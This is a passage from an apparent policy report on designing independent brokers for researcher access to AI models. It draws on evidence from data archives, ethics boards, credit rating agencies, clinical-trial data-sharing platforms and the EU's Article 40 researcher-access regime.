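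This calculation assumes that honest researchers apply to every broker. A proposal takes weeks to write, and many of them will give up after a refusal, though a spy whose job is to get in won't give up so easily. If half of the honest researchers give up after each refusal, the three brokers together still lose about 8% of the sound projects.

The calculation also assumes that the brokers judge independently, although they would probably recruit referees from the same small field. The table shows what happens if their judgments are not independent. "Half shared" means that in half of all cases the three brokers automatically reach the same decision, and in the other half they judge independently.

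| Arrangement | Sound unusual projects refused everywhere | Dangerous applicants admitted somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One broker | 15% | 2% |
| Three, fully independent | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Three, half shared | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Three, with identical scientific judgement but separate security checks | 15% | 5.9% |
| Three, with independent scientific judgement but one security check | 0.3% | 2% |

Three brokers with the same scientific tastes and separate security checks would rescue no projects that a single broker would reject, and they would admit more dangerous people. AI research could easily end up with this arrangement, since the referees would know each other and each broker would vet its own applicants. The 5.9% is probably too high, though, because a forgery that fools one security check is likely to fool the others, so two more checks add less risk than they would if their errors were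 independent.

The best arrangement combines independent scientific judgement with a single security check. Its weakness is that anyone the check wrongly excludes has no second chance.

Dividing brokers by field still gives each applicant only one place to apply, so it reduces either kind of error only if specialists judge applications more accurately. It also creates gaps between fields. A study of whether chatbots can talk people into sending money to criminals could belong to the cybersecurity broker or the one for effects on users, and each might send it to the other.

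### Access and the choice of questions

The case for several brokers assumes that access rules change what researchers study. There is good evidence for this from biology and economics.

Biological resource centres store cell lines, microorganisms and DNA and supply them to laboratories. The economists Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern compared 108 published articles whose materials had suddenly moved from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest of these centres, with 108 similar articles whose materials had not become easier or harder to get. Citations of the articles whose materials moved rose by 57% to 135% after the move, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. The gain was 116% for articles from lesser-known journals and 70% for those from leading ones, so easier access seems to have helped obscure work more. The comparison is valid only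 if the collections moved for reasons unrelated to growing interest in those materials.

The evidence on genetically engineered mice is more detailed. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two techniques for engineering mice and restricted how academics could use the resulting mice. In the late 1990s it signed two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gave academics a free, simple licence and removed DuPont's claims on later discoveries. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to 2,171 articles that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered 130 of these mice, and the others served as the comparison group.

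Citations of articles on the newly available mice rose by 30% relative to the others. Citations by scientists who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had was not statistically significant. The number of new keywords in the citing papers rose by 26%, but the number of old keywords didn't increase. Most of the growth therefore came from new people and new topics. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) reached the same conclusion in the published version and found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new mice. The second finding is mildly reassuring for AI developers who worry that sharing would weaken the incentive to build new models, though academics did much of the mouse engineering and developers build models for profit.

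The US Census Bureau's data centres are closer to a broker because they handle confidential material. Economists who want its records on individual people and firms have mostly had to work in secure rooms with a Census employee on site. The bureau expanded the network to 31 centres between 1994 and 2019. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compared empirical economists at universities that gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere. A centre on campus raised use of the data by 116% to 118% of the average, and the economists there published about 18% more in top-ranked outlets.

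Some of the gain went to economists who never used a centre but cited its findings or had colleagues who used it. They moved towards the same topics and methods. The study found no sign that centres opened at universities whose research was already growing faster, which would have made their effect look bigger than it was.

Distance did the most harm to economists at less prestigious universities. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) found that the data's users were still mainly established researchers from prestigious institutions. A secure room on the other side of the country could have the same effect on a broker's applicants, even if the broker treated every proposal fairly.

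However, none of these studies compares one gatekeeper with several. The Jackson Laboratory, which distributed the mice, and the American Type Culture Collection are both large central suppliers. The Census data centres are in many places but all follow the Census Bureau's rules. Research became more diverse because access became cheaper or closer, so a single broker with easy terms might increase diversity as much as three with strict terms. Its selection criteria would matter a great deal, though. By law, the Census Bureau can open its data only to projects that clearly benefit its own programmes. A broker that could approve only studies useful to developers would exclude many questions that outsiders are best placed to ask.

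### Competition between rating agencies

There is also evidence that competing gatekeepers become too lenient. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

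As Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings went up, became less closely related to the bonds' market yields, and became worse at predicting which firms would default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, firms with risky ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with safe ratings. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

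Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default just as well where competition was stronger, which suggests that Fitch had not just grown in industries where default was hard to predict. They also repeated the analysis using market shares projected from Fitch's 1995 position, which later events could not have affected.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disagreed. They used the same measure of competition, Fitch's share, but found no relation between it and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence from other countries supports Becker and Milbourn. In a study covering 25 years, summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), its professors Mingyi Hung and Shiheng Wang and their colleagues found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after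 losing market power. In Japan, for example, S&P's ratings rose relative to its ratings elsewhere after American regulators recognised a Japanese rival in 2007.

On balance, competition probably made ratings more generous, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Dominance had drawbacks too. The international study found that stricter ratings came with more false warnings, and that investors partly ignored ratings they thought too harsh. A dominant broker could likewise be too strict and refuse sound projects.

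Brokers funded by a levy would have less reason than rating agencies to please applicants, though they might still want to show many projects to whoever approves their budgets. Competition for developers threatens security less than it threatens the choice of studies, because a developer is unlikely to reward lax security but might well reward a broker that turns down embarrassing studies. Competing brokers could therefore be both lenient with applicants and reluctant to approve studies that might embarrass developers.

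### Shopping for an ethics board

American research ethics boards are the closest match to a system of several brokers under common rules. Most medical research on people needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), and all boards that review federally funded studies follow the same federal standards. Many boards belong to universities, but independent commercial boards also review studies for a fee.

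For GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators invented a surgical device, a company to make it and a researcher with a forged medical licence. They sent a proposed study of the device to three commercial ethics boards, chosen partly because they required little paperwork. One board approved it after minor edits, without checking the false claim that the FDA had cleared the device. Its minutes described the study as "probably very safe". A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, advertised "Fast Approval!" and received a study involving surgery from a real company.

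Coast IRB was the board that approved the device. The FDA then sent the board a warning letter listing five "serious violations", and it soon closed, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*. In a press release carried by Applied Clinical Trials, its chief executive protested that no patient in a study it had reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm.

Two of the three boards did their job, but an applicant needs only one approval. The test shows that boards following the same rules applied different standards. It doesn't show how common careless boards were, because three boards chosen for light paperwork are not a fair sample. It also doesn't show that real companies shopped around after a refusal.

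Inspections were too rare to compensate. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports about 2,300 boards in the United States. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal 2010 and 2021, and the health department's own office aimed for three or four routine ones a year. At the FDA's rate, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it.

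Competition also didn't stop mergers from reducing the number of independent boards. These boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. By 2021, two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' drug reviews, according to Mad in America's *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research*. Competing brokers with high fixed costs might also merge, leaving researchers with one or two gatekeepers whose power nobody had planned.

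Since 2020, the government has generally required approval from only one board for a study that the health department supports at several institutions. This saves time and prevents contradictory demands, but it removes the chance that a second board will notice what the first missed.

### The restricted models of 2026

The staged releases to selected organisations and the June shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 clearly changed who could study the strongest models in 2026. Nobody seems to have measured whether these restrictions also changed who studies what.

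The research on mice suggests that newcomers lose the most from such restrictions, since they gained the most when DuPont's restrictions ended. But access to ordinary products was growing at the same time, through programmes such as OpenAI's free accounts for scientists. Most likely, more people studied ordinary chatbots while fewer could study the strongest models in the first weeks after release.

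The method from the mouse study could test this. Researchers could compare papers about a restricted model with papers about a model that the same developer released openly, and count the new authors, institutions and topics for each. The June shutdown was probably too short to have a measurable effect, so the staged releases would make a better test. The comparison would miss an important loss if a team can't get the model it wants and studies another one instead, because the number of papers stays the same while a question about the restricted model goes unanswered. A broker could record this loss by publishing which models applicants asked for and which they received.

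### Four remedies

Common minimum standards are the best protection against dangerous applicants who try one broker after another. The brokers would share one security check and a register of people who had failed it. The ethics boards' experience suggests that the standards also need regular tests, and an inspector could copy GAO's method by sending fake applicants to every broker. Register entries should expire, and people should be able to challenge them, because a mistaken entry would bar someone from every broker.

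A second-opinion route helps unusual projects more. A separate panel would automatically reread every proposal that the broker refused on scientific grounds. If the panel judged independently, wrongful refusals would fall from 15% to about 2% (0.15 × 0.15). If it simply deferred to the broker half of the time, they would fall only to about 9%, so the panel should draw its referees from other disciplines or countries. The panel would not review proposals that failed the security check, so the chance of admitting a dangerous applicant would stay at 2%.

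A reserved share could supply the places the panel awards. A broker with 100 places might keep ten for unusual projects. If the staff decided what counted as unusual, they could give those places to their friends, so a measurable rule would be safer. The places could go to proposals on which referees' scores differed most, or to applicants who had never used the broker before. More of these projects will fail, and anyone reviewing the broker should expect that.

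Lotteries limit the staff's discretion further. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013, drawing at random from the proposals that meet its criteria. Suppose 150 proposals qualify for a broker's 100 places, and five of them would embarrass a developer. Staff who ranked the proposals could quietly reject all five, but a fair draw would have only about a 0.4% chance of rejecting them all. A lottery can't help a sound project that referees wrongly rejected as unqualified, though, and here it would also turn away a third of the qualified projects by luck.

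These remedies can work together without separate brokers. One institution could run the security check, the secure facility and the negotiations with developers. Three panels with their own referees could each award a third of the places and review one another's refusals. If each extra panel cost $500,000 a year, the two extra panels would use the money for about four projects, while three separate brokers would use the money for about 50. Anyone who captured the shared security staff could still block studies from all three panels, so each panel should publish a count of the studies it approved that the security staff stopped.

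## Research archives governed by their members

However many panels a broker has, someone has to appoint them, approve the budget and choose the director. Two social science archives show how this can work when neither a company nor a president is in charge. The universities that use the American archive elect its governing body. Users of the British archive have no vote, and a public research council funds the service several years at a time. Both archives have lasted more than half a century.

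### Members and their votes

The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR) collects, checks and documents surveys and other data, and supplies them to researchers. The political scientist Warren Miller founded it in 1962 at the University of Michigan, whose election surveys were too expensive for most universities to repeat. By mid-2024 it had 823 member institutions.

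ICPSR's *Constitution* gives each member one vote, however much it pays, and each member chooses a representative to cast it. The representatives elect a Council of 12. Under ICPSR's bylaws, Council members serve four years, half of the seats are up for election every two years, and candidates must come from member institutions. The Council approves the budget and sets the dues, but must give a year's notice of any increase. Two-thirds of the Council can change the bylaws, and so can a majority of the representatives. Companies can subscribe to the data but can't vote or join the Council, a rule that a broker could apply to developers.

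The elections may give members less choice than these rules suggest. The nominating committee consists of the chair, the Council members in the second half of their terms and at least two outsiders whom the chair picks. Representatives can add candidates, but ICPSR describes its members as approving six new Council members in each election, so contested elections may be rare.

The bylaws also let each member decide where its dues come from. This is harmless in an archive, but in a broker it would let a developer collect votes by paying the dues of friendly institutions. A broker's bylaws should forbid developers from paying other institutions' dues.

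### What the host university controls

ICPSR is part of the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, and the university employs its staff. ICPSR's *Memorandum of Agreement* with the university, signed in 1998, divides power over ICPSR's director between the Council and the institute. The Council chooses a candidate from a joint committee's shortlist, and the institute's director then makes the offer, sets the salary and appoints the person for up to five years. About a year before the term ends, a committee of two institute researchers, one ICPSR manager and two Council members reviews the ICPSR director's work. The Council then decides whether to look for someone else.

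The memorandum has no rule on dismissing a director mid-term, but the university could presumably dismiss one, since the director is its employee. The university also fills vacancies. The institute's director appoints an interim director for up to a year, and for a second year if the Council's chair agrees. Margaret Levenstein stepped down as ICPSR's director after ten years, and her deputy, Trent Alexander, became interim director on 1 September 2026, as ICPSR (2026) had announced. Nothing suggests a dispute, but a hostile host could use the same rule to put its own choice in charge for a year. A broker's elected board should therefore appoint any interim director itself.

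The Council's power over the budget is awkward to use. Under the memorandum, rejecting two drafts in a row counts as a year's notice that ICPSR is leaving Michigan. The Council approved the budgets for fiscal 2025 and 2026 unanimously, but few members would vote against a budget if a second rejection meant finding a new host. Milder pressure, in the form of questions from Council members, has worked better. It led ICPSR to reform its budgeting in 2021, and staff have since built a tool that shows each project's finances.

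Either side can end the agreement on a year's notice. The consortium then keeps its remaining money and the right to redistribute the data, and the university keeps the computers and office equipment. This is probably the members' best protection, because it lets them take the collection elsewhere, though they would lose many of the staff, who work for Michigan. A broker should likewise sign its access agreements in its own name, so that it keeps them if it leaves its host.

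### Where ICPSR's money comes from

ICPSR (2024) reported revenue of $27.4 million for the fiscal year ending in June 2024. Grants and contracts together brought in $20 million (73%), dues $4.7 million (17%), and a summer school in research methods $1.9 million (7%).

The average member therefore paid about $5,700. With the same number of members and the same average dues, a broker could cover about 16% of a $30 million budget. Covering all of it would require average dues of more than $36,000, and poorer universities would leave first. Dues can pay for a broker's elections and some of its staff, but not its computing.

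ICPSR depends on grants even more than the 73% suggests. Most grants include an extra percentage for overheads, called indirect costs. In fiscal 2024, these payments and a related computing charge supplied $8.4 million (54%) of the $15.6 million that ICPSR had for everything outside individual projects, while dues supplied 30%, according to ICPSR's *October 3-4, 2024 Council Minutes* (2024). So when a sponsor ends a grant, the archive also loses money for its shared staff and systems.

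### The grants that ended in 2025

In 2025 ICPSR lost grants from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Science Foundation and the Institute of Museum and Library Services. According to ICPSR's *Council Minutes* (2025), Levenstein told the Council in June that losing the CDC's money was particularly painful, but she still expected a surplus of $1.6 million for the year, and ICPSR had about $10 million in reserve. The minutes don't give the value of the lost grants, so it's hard to tell how severely the losses tested ICPSR. It helped that ICPSR had more than 160 sponsored projects, which each brought in an average of about $125,000 a year.

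The reserve equals about a third of ICPSR's $30 million total budget, and Levenstein wanted to raise it to half. The memorandum requires far less: three months of staff costs plus the projected cost of closing. A broker would need an even larger reserve than ICPSR's, since it would have to finish two-year projects after its income stopped.

Dues were steadier than grants, but politics and budget cuts could still reduce them. Sweden decided to end its national membership after fiscal 2026 to save money, and ICPSR forecast that dues would fall about 5% short of that year's target. ICPSR tries hard to keep members that are struggling to pay. It subsidises a few memberships, and a member that can't pay one year's dues can repay them over up to five years. Members that leave must normally stop using the data, which discourages them from dropping out between projects. A broker could copy ICPSR's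 flexibility about dues, but it should let researchers at a departing university finish their studies.

Levenstein told the Council that pressure tied to federal funding was also leading researchers to censor themselves and narrow their agendas, damage that doesn't appear in the accounts. ICPSR faces another threat from the National Science Foundation, which pays for a large project to modernise its systems. *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* (Spitalniak, 2026) reported that the foundation planned to close its social science unit in fiscal 2027 and that the plaintiffs called the decision unilateral and unlawful. An archive with 160 projects can absorb the loss of a few, but many of its sponsors are part of the same government and could withdraw together.

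### The UK Data Service

Britain's Social Science Research Council, unrelated to the American body of the same name, set up a data bank at the University of Essex in 1967. The council became the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) in 1983, and the data bank eventually became the UK Data Archive. Since 2012 the archive has led the UK Data Service, which it runs with other institutions.

The ESRC funds the service for fixed periods. In 2023 it awarded £37.5 million to continue the work until 2030. Five partner organisations share the money, including the University of Manchester, which receives £7 million for training and user support (University of Manchester, *£7m investment in UK Data Service for social science skills training*, 2023). The award began in April 2024 (UK Data Service, 2025) and, if spread evenly over six years, comes to £6.25 million a year. Other public research councils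 also fund specific projects.

Researchers don't elect anyone at the UK Data Service, and they usually pay nothing to use it. An independent advisory committee comments on strategy but can't replace the director or block the budget. A copy of a Wikipedia article, *UK Data Service*, describes the committee's members as "critical friends". Essex, the lead university, could presumably dismiss the director. The ESRC has power over the service because it decides whether to commission it again, and on what terms.

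The ESRC has already begun to consider alternatives. It spent £3 million on nine one-year pilots to inform a strategic review of its data services, according to UKRI, its parent body. Some of the pilots tested federated services, in which researchers use data held in several places. A funder ought to look at alternatives from time to time, because an archive has little reason to design its own replacement. But this means the universities that run the service could lose it in 2030 even if its users are happy.

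The archive's dependence on one funder put it at risk in the early 1980s. In late 1981 the education secretary, Keith Joseph, who was sceptical of social science, had Lord Rothschild review the research council, and many academics expected it to be abolished. Rothschild advised against abolition, and the council survived with less money and without the word "science" in its name. If the council had been abolished, the archive would have needed a new sponsor immediately.

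In 2008 the Arts and Humanities Research Council stopped paying for the Arts and Humanities Data Service, a national group of archives whose history section Essex ran. The national service closed, but Essex kept the history collections available. It already had the files, and it had other income to pay for the staff and computers.

### The Five Safes

Some of the service's data are confidential, such as detailed records on individual people and firms. It decides who may use them with a method called the Five Safes, which staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. The method breaks one hard question, whether access is safe, into five:

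- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data, with some public benefit?
- Safe people: do the researchers have the training to follow the rules, and can the service trust them to do so?
- Safe settings: does the place or system where they work prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe data: how easily could someone identify a person from the data themselves?
- Safe outputs: could the results identify anyone once they are published?

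Stricter limits on one aspect of access can make up for looser limits on another. An anonymised file for teaching needs few checks because the data reveal little. For the most sensitive records, researchers have to pass a training course and work in a secure enclave, and staff check every table before it leaves the enclave. The UK Data Service shares control of these decisions with data owners, who set conditions, and with a national panel, which has to approve projects for much confidential government data.

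The method would suit a broker well if the broker replaced the "safe data" check with an assessment of how much harm someone could do with the requested version of the model and level of access. A team that wants to send prompts to a public chatbot could skip most of the checks, while one that wants to alter the internals of a model without safeguards would face strict versions of all five.

The check on outputs is also a better template for prepublication review than the agreements that developers write. The archive's own staff look only for information that could identify someone, and they have no reason to care whether the results embarrass the organisation that supplied the data. This check is harder to apply to AI research. Archive staff can reject any table in which a cell covers fewer than a set number of people, but no similar rule exists for deciding whether a description of how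 to get past a model's safeguards is too dangerous to publish.

Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts argued in a 2020 critique that the Five Safes give no reason to prefer strong technical protections to weak ones, and treat risk as fixed over time. The second criticism matters more for a broker, because a model that seemed harmless may look dangerous after someone finds a new way to exploit it. A broker should therefore ask the five questions again whenever a project is renewed or the model changes.

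### Who can do what

| Decision | ICPSR | UK Data Service |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the director | The Council, when a term ends; probably the university at other times | Probably Essex, as the lead university |
| Change the access rules | The Council or a majority of members, within the law and depositors' terms | The service and the ESRC, within the law and data owners' terms |
| End the arrangement | Michigan or the Council, on a year's notice | The ESRC, by not renewing the award |

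Governments can limit whom an archive shares data with, and the archive's members cannot vote to change those limits. In 2025 ICPSR was taking legal advice on US restrictions on sharing bulk data with users in six countries, including China and Russia.

Researchers have more influence over policy at ICPSR, at least through their universities, while the UK Data Service has a simpler budget and knows its main income years ahead. A broker could combine these advantages by having its members elect the board and a public funder pay most of the costs in six-year awards. The funder's review would help keep the board from becoming complacent, and the board would be a check on a funder that wanted particular results.

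### Holding copies and holding access

Disputes with depositors seem to have troubled these archives much less than disputes over money. In the closest recent case to a depositor dispute at ICPSR, the archive itself removed a dataset connected with the American Economic Association from its self-service collection because of security concerns. After discussion, it decided that the data met its standards and were valuable to researchers. ICPSR could make and reverse this decision because it had the files.

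An archive's copies are even more useful when the original owner wants the data to disappear. In 2025 staff and volunteers began copying federal datasets that they feared the new administration would delete, and put them in an ICPSR repository called DataLumos, where the agencies could not remove them. Data Rescue Project volunteers had loaded more than 4,000 datasets, according to the project's *Thank you Maggie Levenstein, outgoing ICPSR Director*.

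Levenstein also told the Council that measures of gender identity and sexuality were disappearing from data. ICPSR can preserve its copies of old surveys, but it can't make an agency repeat the questions in new ones. So an archive still depends on its suppliers for new material, while a broker can lose everything it offers from a developer in one day.

ICPSR holds data from the study of Meta's Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election. For the Meta Content Library, its only role was to review applications, and Meta has since given that job to someone else.

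Old data stay useful, which gives archives another advantage that a broker would lack. ICPSR's most downloaded study in fiscal 2024 was a survey of middle-aged Americans conducted in 1995 and 1996. Researchers sometimes need an old AI model to repeat an experiment or measure change, but most want current models, which developers replace within months.

Models also cost much more to keep available. Suppose a large model needs a server with eight specialised processors that rent for $2.50 an hour each. Running it all year would cost about $175,000 (8 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours), and 20 retired models would cost $3.5 million, more than a tenth of a $30 million budget. The broker could save most of this by running each old model for only a few weeks a year.

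ICPSR supplied about 28,000 downloads of its curated data in a year, and none of them left less data for other users. A broker, by contrast, has a limited number of places, and universities would compete for them. If members voted on projects, they could trade votes for each other's proposals. Members should elect the board, as ICPSR's members do, and leave the choice of projects to referees.

Finally, most depositors want people to use their data, and some have to share it. The ESRC, which pays for the archive, also expects the researchers it funds to offer their data for others to use. Few developers have a similar reason to let outsiders examine their models. A government could give them one by making research access a condition of its contracts with them.

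### Making a broker more like an archive

Like these archives, a broker could have an elected board, income from several sources and published rules. Publishing the rules would cost the least. ICPSR publishes its constitution, its agreement with Michigan and its Council's minutes back to 1995, so an outsider can find out who approved a budget or why a grant ended. A broker would have to keep some of the developers' secrets out of its minutes, but it could still publish the votes.

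The broker could also try to hold copies of more models. Anyone may keep a copy of a model whose weights are public. For closed models, the broker could ask developers to deposit the weights when they stop selling a model, on the condition that the weights are run only in a secure enclave. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it keeps them itself. Developers might resist handing over even old weights, because these could reveal techniques they still use.

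A broker should find it easier to get the right to keep what its researchers collect. A million answers of about 4 kilobytes each would take up only 4 gigabytes. If the access agreement let the broker store prompts, answers, and a record of the model's version and settings, other researchers could check a study's analysis after the developer had withdrawn the model, though they couldn't run new experiments on it.

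## How a broker answers to researchers

An elected board like ICPSR's gives researchers some control over a broker's general policy. It does little for an applicant whom the broker has just refused, or for a team whose promised access hasn't arrived. Accountability to those people has several parts:

- A say in the rules: researchers can influence the criteria before the broker applies them.
- Reasons: a refused applicant learns which criterion the proposal failed, and why.
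- Deadlines: the broker and the developer each have to act by a set date.
- Appeal: someone who didn't make the decision can change it.
- Published records: outsiders can see how the broker treats applicants in general.
- A remedy: researchers get something, such as extra time, when the broker or a developer breaks the rules.

A broker could offer only some of these, but they work poorly alone. For example, if appeals have no deadline, the model an applicant wanted to study may be retired before the appeal is decided.

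### Being consulted and having a vote

Researchers had many chances to comment on the rules for Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that article, national regulators vet researchers who want internal data from the largest online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) records 133 responses to a call for evidence in 2023 and 109 comments on a draft in 2024. Ireland's media regulator surveyed 116 researchers, and the European Research Council ran an 18-month pilot with researchers and officials. But the Commission wrote the rules, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), written by members of the pilot, concluded that significant barriers remained.

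A vote would have let researchers block a rule or replace the people who wrote it. But anyone can respond to a consultation, while a vote needs a list of voters, which is likely to leave out people who have never obtained access. A broker could use both methods. Researchers would elect some of the board, and the broker would have to consult on its criteria and publish an answer to each main objection.

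### Who counts as a researcher

Under Article 40, only people affiliated with a research organisation can get internal data, meaning a university or another body whose main purpose is research or teaching. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that such a definition may exclude organisations that also campaign, which are more likely to study AI's effects on society. Non-profits can use a separate route, but only for data that is already public, according to *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide from ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator. Researchers outside Europe can apply for internal data if they study risks in the EU.

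Requiring an affiliation makes some sense because a university can discipline an employee who leaks data. A freelance journalist has no such employer, but a broker could let a university or non-profit take responsibility for the journalist, who would go through the same training and security checks as everyone else. Journalists should probably have to wait briefly while the broker checks a story for dangerous details, but not have to get a developer's approval.

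Established researchers also have a reason to keep the definition narrow. If 300 people apply for 100 places, each has on average a one in three chance. Excluding 100 newcomers raises the others' chances to one in two. The rule that excludes them could look respectable. For instance, it could require previous publications on model internals, which only people with previous access could have written.

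The voting system can make this worse. If 60% of voters work at well-funded universities and each voter can support 12 candidates for the board's 12 elected seats, that 60% can win every seat. Under proportional representation they would win about seven. Refused applicants should also have a vote. Board members should not be able to apply for access during their terms, a rule Social Science One adopted for its core commission members.

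### Access without control

People outside rich countries may get access to AI models and still have little influence over the research. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI in connection with African languages, users or institutions. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access it needed. They also recorded what ten government AI institutes did in three joint testing exercises run by an international network.

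Kenya, the network's only African member, started by annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili. In the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents, its staff also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But according to the published reports, the exercise's leaders ran those tasks, and the scoring used the leaders' methods. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in a scoring system they didn't control.

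Adan and colleagues argue that participants remain dependent when they get access without control over priorities. They supply labour and knowledge but can't choose the question or repeat the test once the exercise ends. More equipment wouldn't necessarily change this. In one of the twelve projects, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona that ran on a single consumer graphics processor. The African doctors and researchers got credit as co-authors for collecting images but did not design the study or analyse the results.

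Two projects, one Ugandan and one South African, reached what the paper calls high independence, and in both the African teams controlled the design and the resources. Teams that controlled only the design never got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. National income doesn't fully explain the differences, since Canada has no documented record of running models in the exercises. We can't tell from the reports whether Canada or Kenya chose its role, and the reports may cover the leaders' work more fully than that of the other participants.

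The argument still applies to a broker, which would repeat the pattern if it only offered African teams places on studies designed elsewhere. Teams should be able to propose their own questions, run the models themselves, choose how to score the results, publish separately and keep the datasets they build. Their access should last for several years. Adan and colleagues recommend similar conditions for joint testing, and Kenya's role in the 2025 exercise did not fully meet any of them. Even if a broker met all these conditions, a developer could still withdraw its model.

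### Brokers that drug companies pay for

Medicine has more than a decade of experience with brokers that depend on companies for both money and data. The Yale University Open Data Access project (YODA) began in 2011 with the medical device maker Medtronic, which paid for Yale to commission two independent reviews of a protein it sold for spinal surgery. The reviews, published in 2013, found little or no advantage over the usual bone graft. This is one case, but it shows that a company can pay a broker and still get unfavorable findings.

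YODA has also passed trial records to outside researchers since 2013, according to Olena in *Data Sharing in Action*. Yale, rather than the company, makes the final decision on each request. More than 500 trials are available, according to Yale's guide *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. YODA depends heavily on its current partners, Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, which was Johnson & Johnson's consumer health business until 2023. It also keeps a public page on trials it found to be unavailable, and notes when a later assessment changes that. A broker could keep a similar page for AI models that developers withhold.

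Vivli, a non-profit launched in 2018, lists several thousand clinical trials and charges the companies and institutions that contribute them. Contributors can leave decisions about access to an independent panel or use their own review process, so a researcher who requests data from two companies' trials may have to satisfy two different sets of reviewers. A broker of access to AI models should not let developers choose who reviews requests.

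Ann Marie Navar and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2016 that YODA and two similar platforms offered about 3,300 trials, of which researchers had requested only about 15%. A broker should therefore publish how many people request access, how many studies it supports, and how many papers result, as well as its approval rate. A broker that approves 18 of 20 requests has a higher approval rate than one that approves 120 of 200, but it supports far less research.

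YODA's independence is a good model for AI brokers, but its success in getting data may not carry over. Drug companies usually share data from finished trials, and medical journals expect authors to say whether they will share their data. An AI developer would be giving access to a product it still sells, and it faces no similar expectation.

### Article 40 in its first year

Article 40 replaces the company's consent with a legal duty. It works in these steps:

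1. The researcher applies through an official portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
2. The platform's regulator makes the final decision, normally within 80 working days. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. They cover affiliation, independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, security, asking for no more data than necessary, relevance to risks in the EU, and free publication of the results.
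3. If the researcher passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data and publishes a summary.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on narrow grounds such as a serious danger to security. The regulator then has 15 days to reply.
5. The two sides can go to mediation, and the regulator can consult independent experts.
6. The researcher gets access, which the regulator can later withdraw.

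Researchers had filed 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators had still approved none by 16 September, nearly 11 months after the portal opened, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which is Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

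*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the refusals. A team at two Dutch universities wanted TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the portal's first day. The Irish regulator refused them on 19 February 2026 because they had failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, they hadn't proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't accept. Two members of the team had taken part in the European Research Council's pilot.

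Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before much of the official guidance existed and treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure that needed help from university lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. But they had helped to test the procedure, and if they couldn't get through it, it is too hard for ordinary applicants. Language had already caused trouble in 2024, when one authority rejected requests that weren't in its national language. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* reports that these were among 27 test requests made across all EU member states, which produced no meaningful data. All 27 came before the detailed rules, so they mainly show that the authorities were unprepared.

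In theory, a legal right to access removes a broker's fear of offending a developer. Under Article 40, however, platforms have hardly had a chance to object, because applications have not got past the regulators. A law that compels developers to open their models could also shift the delay to whoever vets the researchers. But the EU's regulators may get faster as guidance improves, and internal platform data can include sensitive personal records, which justify more checks than most experiments on a model would need.

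Bruns notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, because the law has no category for AI services. Researchers could therefore use Article 40 to request OpenAI's data on risks connected with the service, but the article was not written to let them experiment on the model's internals.

### When a platform breaks the rules

Researchers apply directly to the platforms for public data. Bruns reports from another talk that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Differences between applicants could partly explain the gap, but it is large enough to justify an investigation, and nobody would have noticed it without published counts.

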